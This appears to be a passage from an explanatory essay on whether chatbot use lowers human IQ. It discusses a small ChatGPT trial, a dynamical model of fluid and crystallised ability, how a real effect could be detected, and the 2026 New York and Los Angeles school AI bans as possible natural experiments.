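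One small trial has used IQ subtests to study the effects of AI itself. Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, randomly assigned 30 adults to do puzzles, reading exercises and other tasks with or without ChatGPT, in eight sessions over four weeks. Before and after, everyone took four WAIS subtests covering arithmetic, vocabulary, similarities between words, and missing details in pictures. People with ChatGPT did better on several of the tasks, but their subtest scores changed no differently from the others'. With 15 people in each group, the trial could reliably have detected only a difference of roughly 10 to 15 IQ points, so it rules out a very large drop after a few hours of use but little else.

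AI might also lower scores by reducing people's motivation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which reports Liu and colleagues' experiments, warns that sustained use could erode "cognitive and motivational capacities". Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's disposition to think among the unanswered questions.

### Children who never learn the skill

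Unlike the adults in these studies, a child who starts using a chatbot at eight may never learn some skills properly. This is the best reason to doubt that the reassuring results about adults apply to the next generation. Cash and colleagues say that offloading might do more harm in early childhood.

The studies of commercial television and calculators give the worry some support, because they found the clearest harm among younger children. If abilities help one another grow, as mutualism holds, a gap that opens at age eight can widen over ten more years of schooling and disrupt more development than one that opens at forty.

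Researchers have also measured schooling's effect on IQ directly, so we can use it to make a forecast about children without guessing about transfer. In studies of policy changes, an extra year of education raised IQ by about 2.1 points. If AI deprived half of all children of a full school year's worth of practice, spread over their childhood, the average IQ of all children would fall by about 1 point. That is between the 0.2 and 2.3 points of the hypothetical case. The estimate relies on the untested assumption that handing an hour of homework to a chatbot lowers a child's IQ as much as missing an hour of school.

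The harm may be smaller than expected, because some children would spend the time saved on other learning and some would use AI as a tutor. Pupils who miss a skill at one age may also pick it up later. But no study has followed children who grew up with chatbots, so the arguments for and against lasting harm both rest on analogy.

### A mathematical model without the key numbers

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, try to work out what years of AI use might do. Their model follows a person's fluid reasoning, F, and crystallised knowledge, K, over time. Without AI, the two change according to

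yearly change in F = constant − a × F + b × K

yearly change in K = constant − c × K + d × F.

The numbers a and c lower each ability, while b and d describe how much each ability supports the other, as when reasoning helps someone learn or knowledge helps someone reason. With the chosen values, F settles at about 88 and K at about 105 on the IQ scale, which roughly describes a 60-year-old who scored 100 on both at age 20.

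In the model, AI changes a, b, c and d, and it changes them more as machine capability rises relative to human capability. Suppose AI makes fluid reasoning fade faster, by increasing a, but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, by increasing d. If the percentage increase in d is smaller than that in a, both abilities end up lower. If it is more than 1.89 times as large, both end up higher. If it is between 1 and 1.89 times as large, knowledge rises while reasoning falls.

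In one set of examples, the damage to reasoning stays fixed while the help with learning varies. With little help, F falls by 5.8 points and K by 4.1. With a lot of help, F rises by 2.3 points and K by 12.2. Other settings produce either a tipping point, beyond which the model has no stable level with positive knowledge, or a 31.5-year cycle in which both abilities rise and fall.

None of these results is a forecast, because nobody has measured how AI changes a, b, c or d. Jolakoski and colleagues tried a range of sizes for those effects rather than estimating them from data, and they know of no multi-year record that would make an estimate possible. They also chose the starting values of a, b, c and d to reproduce an assumed course of ageing. It is also unknown how fast AI capability grows and how much that growth depends on human ability.

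The model also requires a score for AI on a human scale. Jolakoski and colleagues put AI's score at 54% of the human level, which gives it 8% of its maximum effect on the coefficients. At the human level, it would have 50%. Scoring AI differently could therefore turn a small predicted effect into a large one.

The model can't test whether effects transfer between fluid and crystallised abilities, because b and d assume that each ability supports the other. Damage to one therefore tends to lower the other. The model is useful mainly for showing what to measure. Researchers could begin to estimate the missing numbers by testing the same AI users every year in both reasoning and knowledge.

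### How to detect a real effect

Those tests would have to be taken without AI. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) argues that studies of people working with AI need regular checks that isolate the human's contribution, such as short tasks done alone. Otherwise, improvements in the chatbot could be mistaken for improvements in the user. To compare cohorts, examiners should also keep the questions the same, supervise the test, and check that each subtest measures the same ability in the same way across cohorts (measurement invariance).

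A loss confined to one skill can still lower the total score noticeably. Suppose a test has ten equally weighted subtests that correlate with each other at 0.5. If half the population lost 0.3 SD on arithmetic and nothing on the other nine subtests, the average total would fall by about 0.3 IQ points. That is more than the 0.2-point loss of general reasoning in the hypothetical case, and researchers could distinguish the two only by looking at separate subtest scores.

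Sample size is a smaller problem. If a country tests 30,000 people a year, the standard error of each year's average is 15 / √30,000, or about 0.09 points. The standard error of the difference between two years is about 0.12 points, so a fall of 2.3 points would be unmistakable. A fall of 0.2 points could be chance, but comparing five-year averages would usually detect a real fall of that size.

Confounding, in which something else changes along with AI use, is much harder to deal with. Norwegian scores were falling by about 0.2 points a year long before chatbots, so one year of that trend would equal the whole effect in the low-transfer case. A small change in who takes the test could also hide the effect. If the people an army tests averaged 100, and it stopped testing the 5% it was least likely to call up, who averaged 90, the average would rise by about 0.5 points.

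Comparing siblings would remove the effect of changes in the mix of families. If chatbots reached a household when one child was 16 and another was 8, the younger would have had them for far more of childhood. But the younger child would also have had different teachers and apps, and perhaps lived through a pandemic at a different age. Sibling comparisons can isolate the effect of AI only if some families got access earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their children's ability.

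School bans might provide such differences. Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York schools did so in January 2023, but by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Those bans were too brief for researchers to learn much from them. Both districts imposed new bans in September 2026.

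New York's ban is a one-year "pause" on AI use by pupils through eighth grade, when American children are about 13. Gould (2026) reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that it covers about 600,000 children, with exceptions for assistive technology. High-school students may still use AI in limited ways. Los Angeles has blocked generative AI on all student laptops and tablets, according to Dale (2026) in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Merod (2026) reports in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* that the ban runs through the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its policy.

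The obvious comparison in New York is between eighth-graders, who lose AI at school, and ninth-graders, who keep some of it:

effect of the ban = (change in eighth grade − change in ninth grade) in New York − the same difference in cities without a ban.

Unfortunately, New York also limited the same children's use of individual devices in class at the same time. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that the new limits are 30 minutes a day in grades three to five and 45 minutes in middle school. If the eighth-graders improved, researchers couldn't tell whether less AI or less screen time was the cause. Los Angeles banned AI in every grade, so it has no unaffected grade to compare with.

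Pupils can still use chatbots at home on their own devices, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*. If a ban removed a fifth of their AI use and the effect were proportional, the average would change by only a fifth of the figures in the hypothetical case. That is 0.45 points with full transfer and less than 0.05 with 10% transfer, even if a year were long enough for the whole effect to appear. The number of pupils would also make the result look more precise than it is, because New York and Los Angeles are only two districts, and a new reading programme or a teachers' strike in either could move scores by more than that.

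New York could learn far more from how it ends the pause than from the pause itself. If the city let schools bring AI back in a random order, chance alone would decide which pupils had it at school a year or two before others. The device limits could stay the same in every school. Researchers would need to add a supervised figure-reasoning test to the usual reading and mathematics exams, and to ask pupils what they use at home. Home use would still shrink the difference between schools, but any difference that remained would be much easier to attribute to AI.
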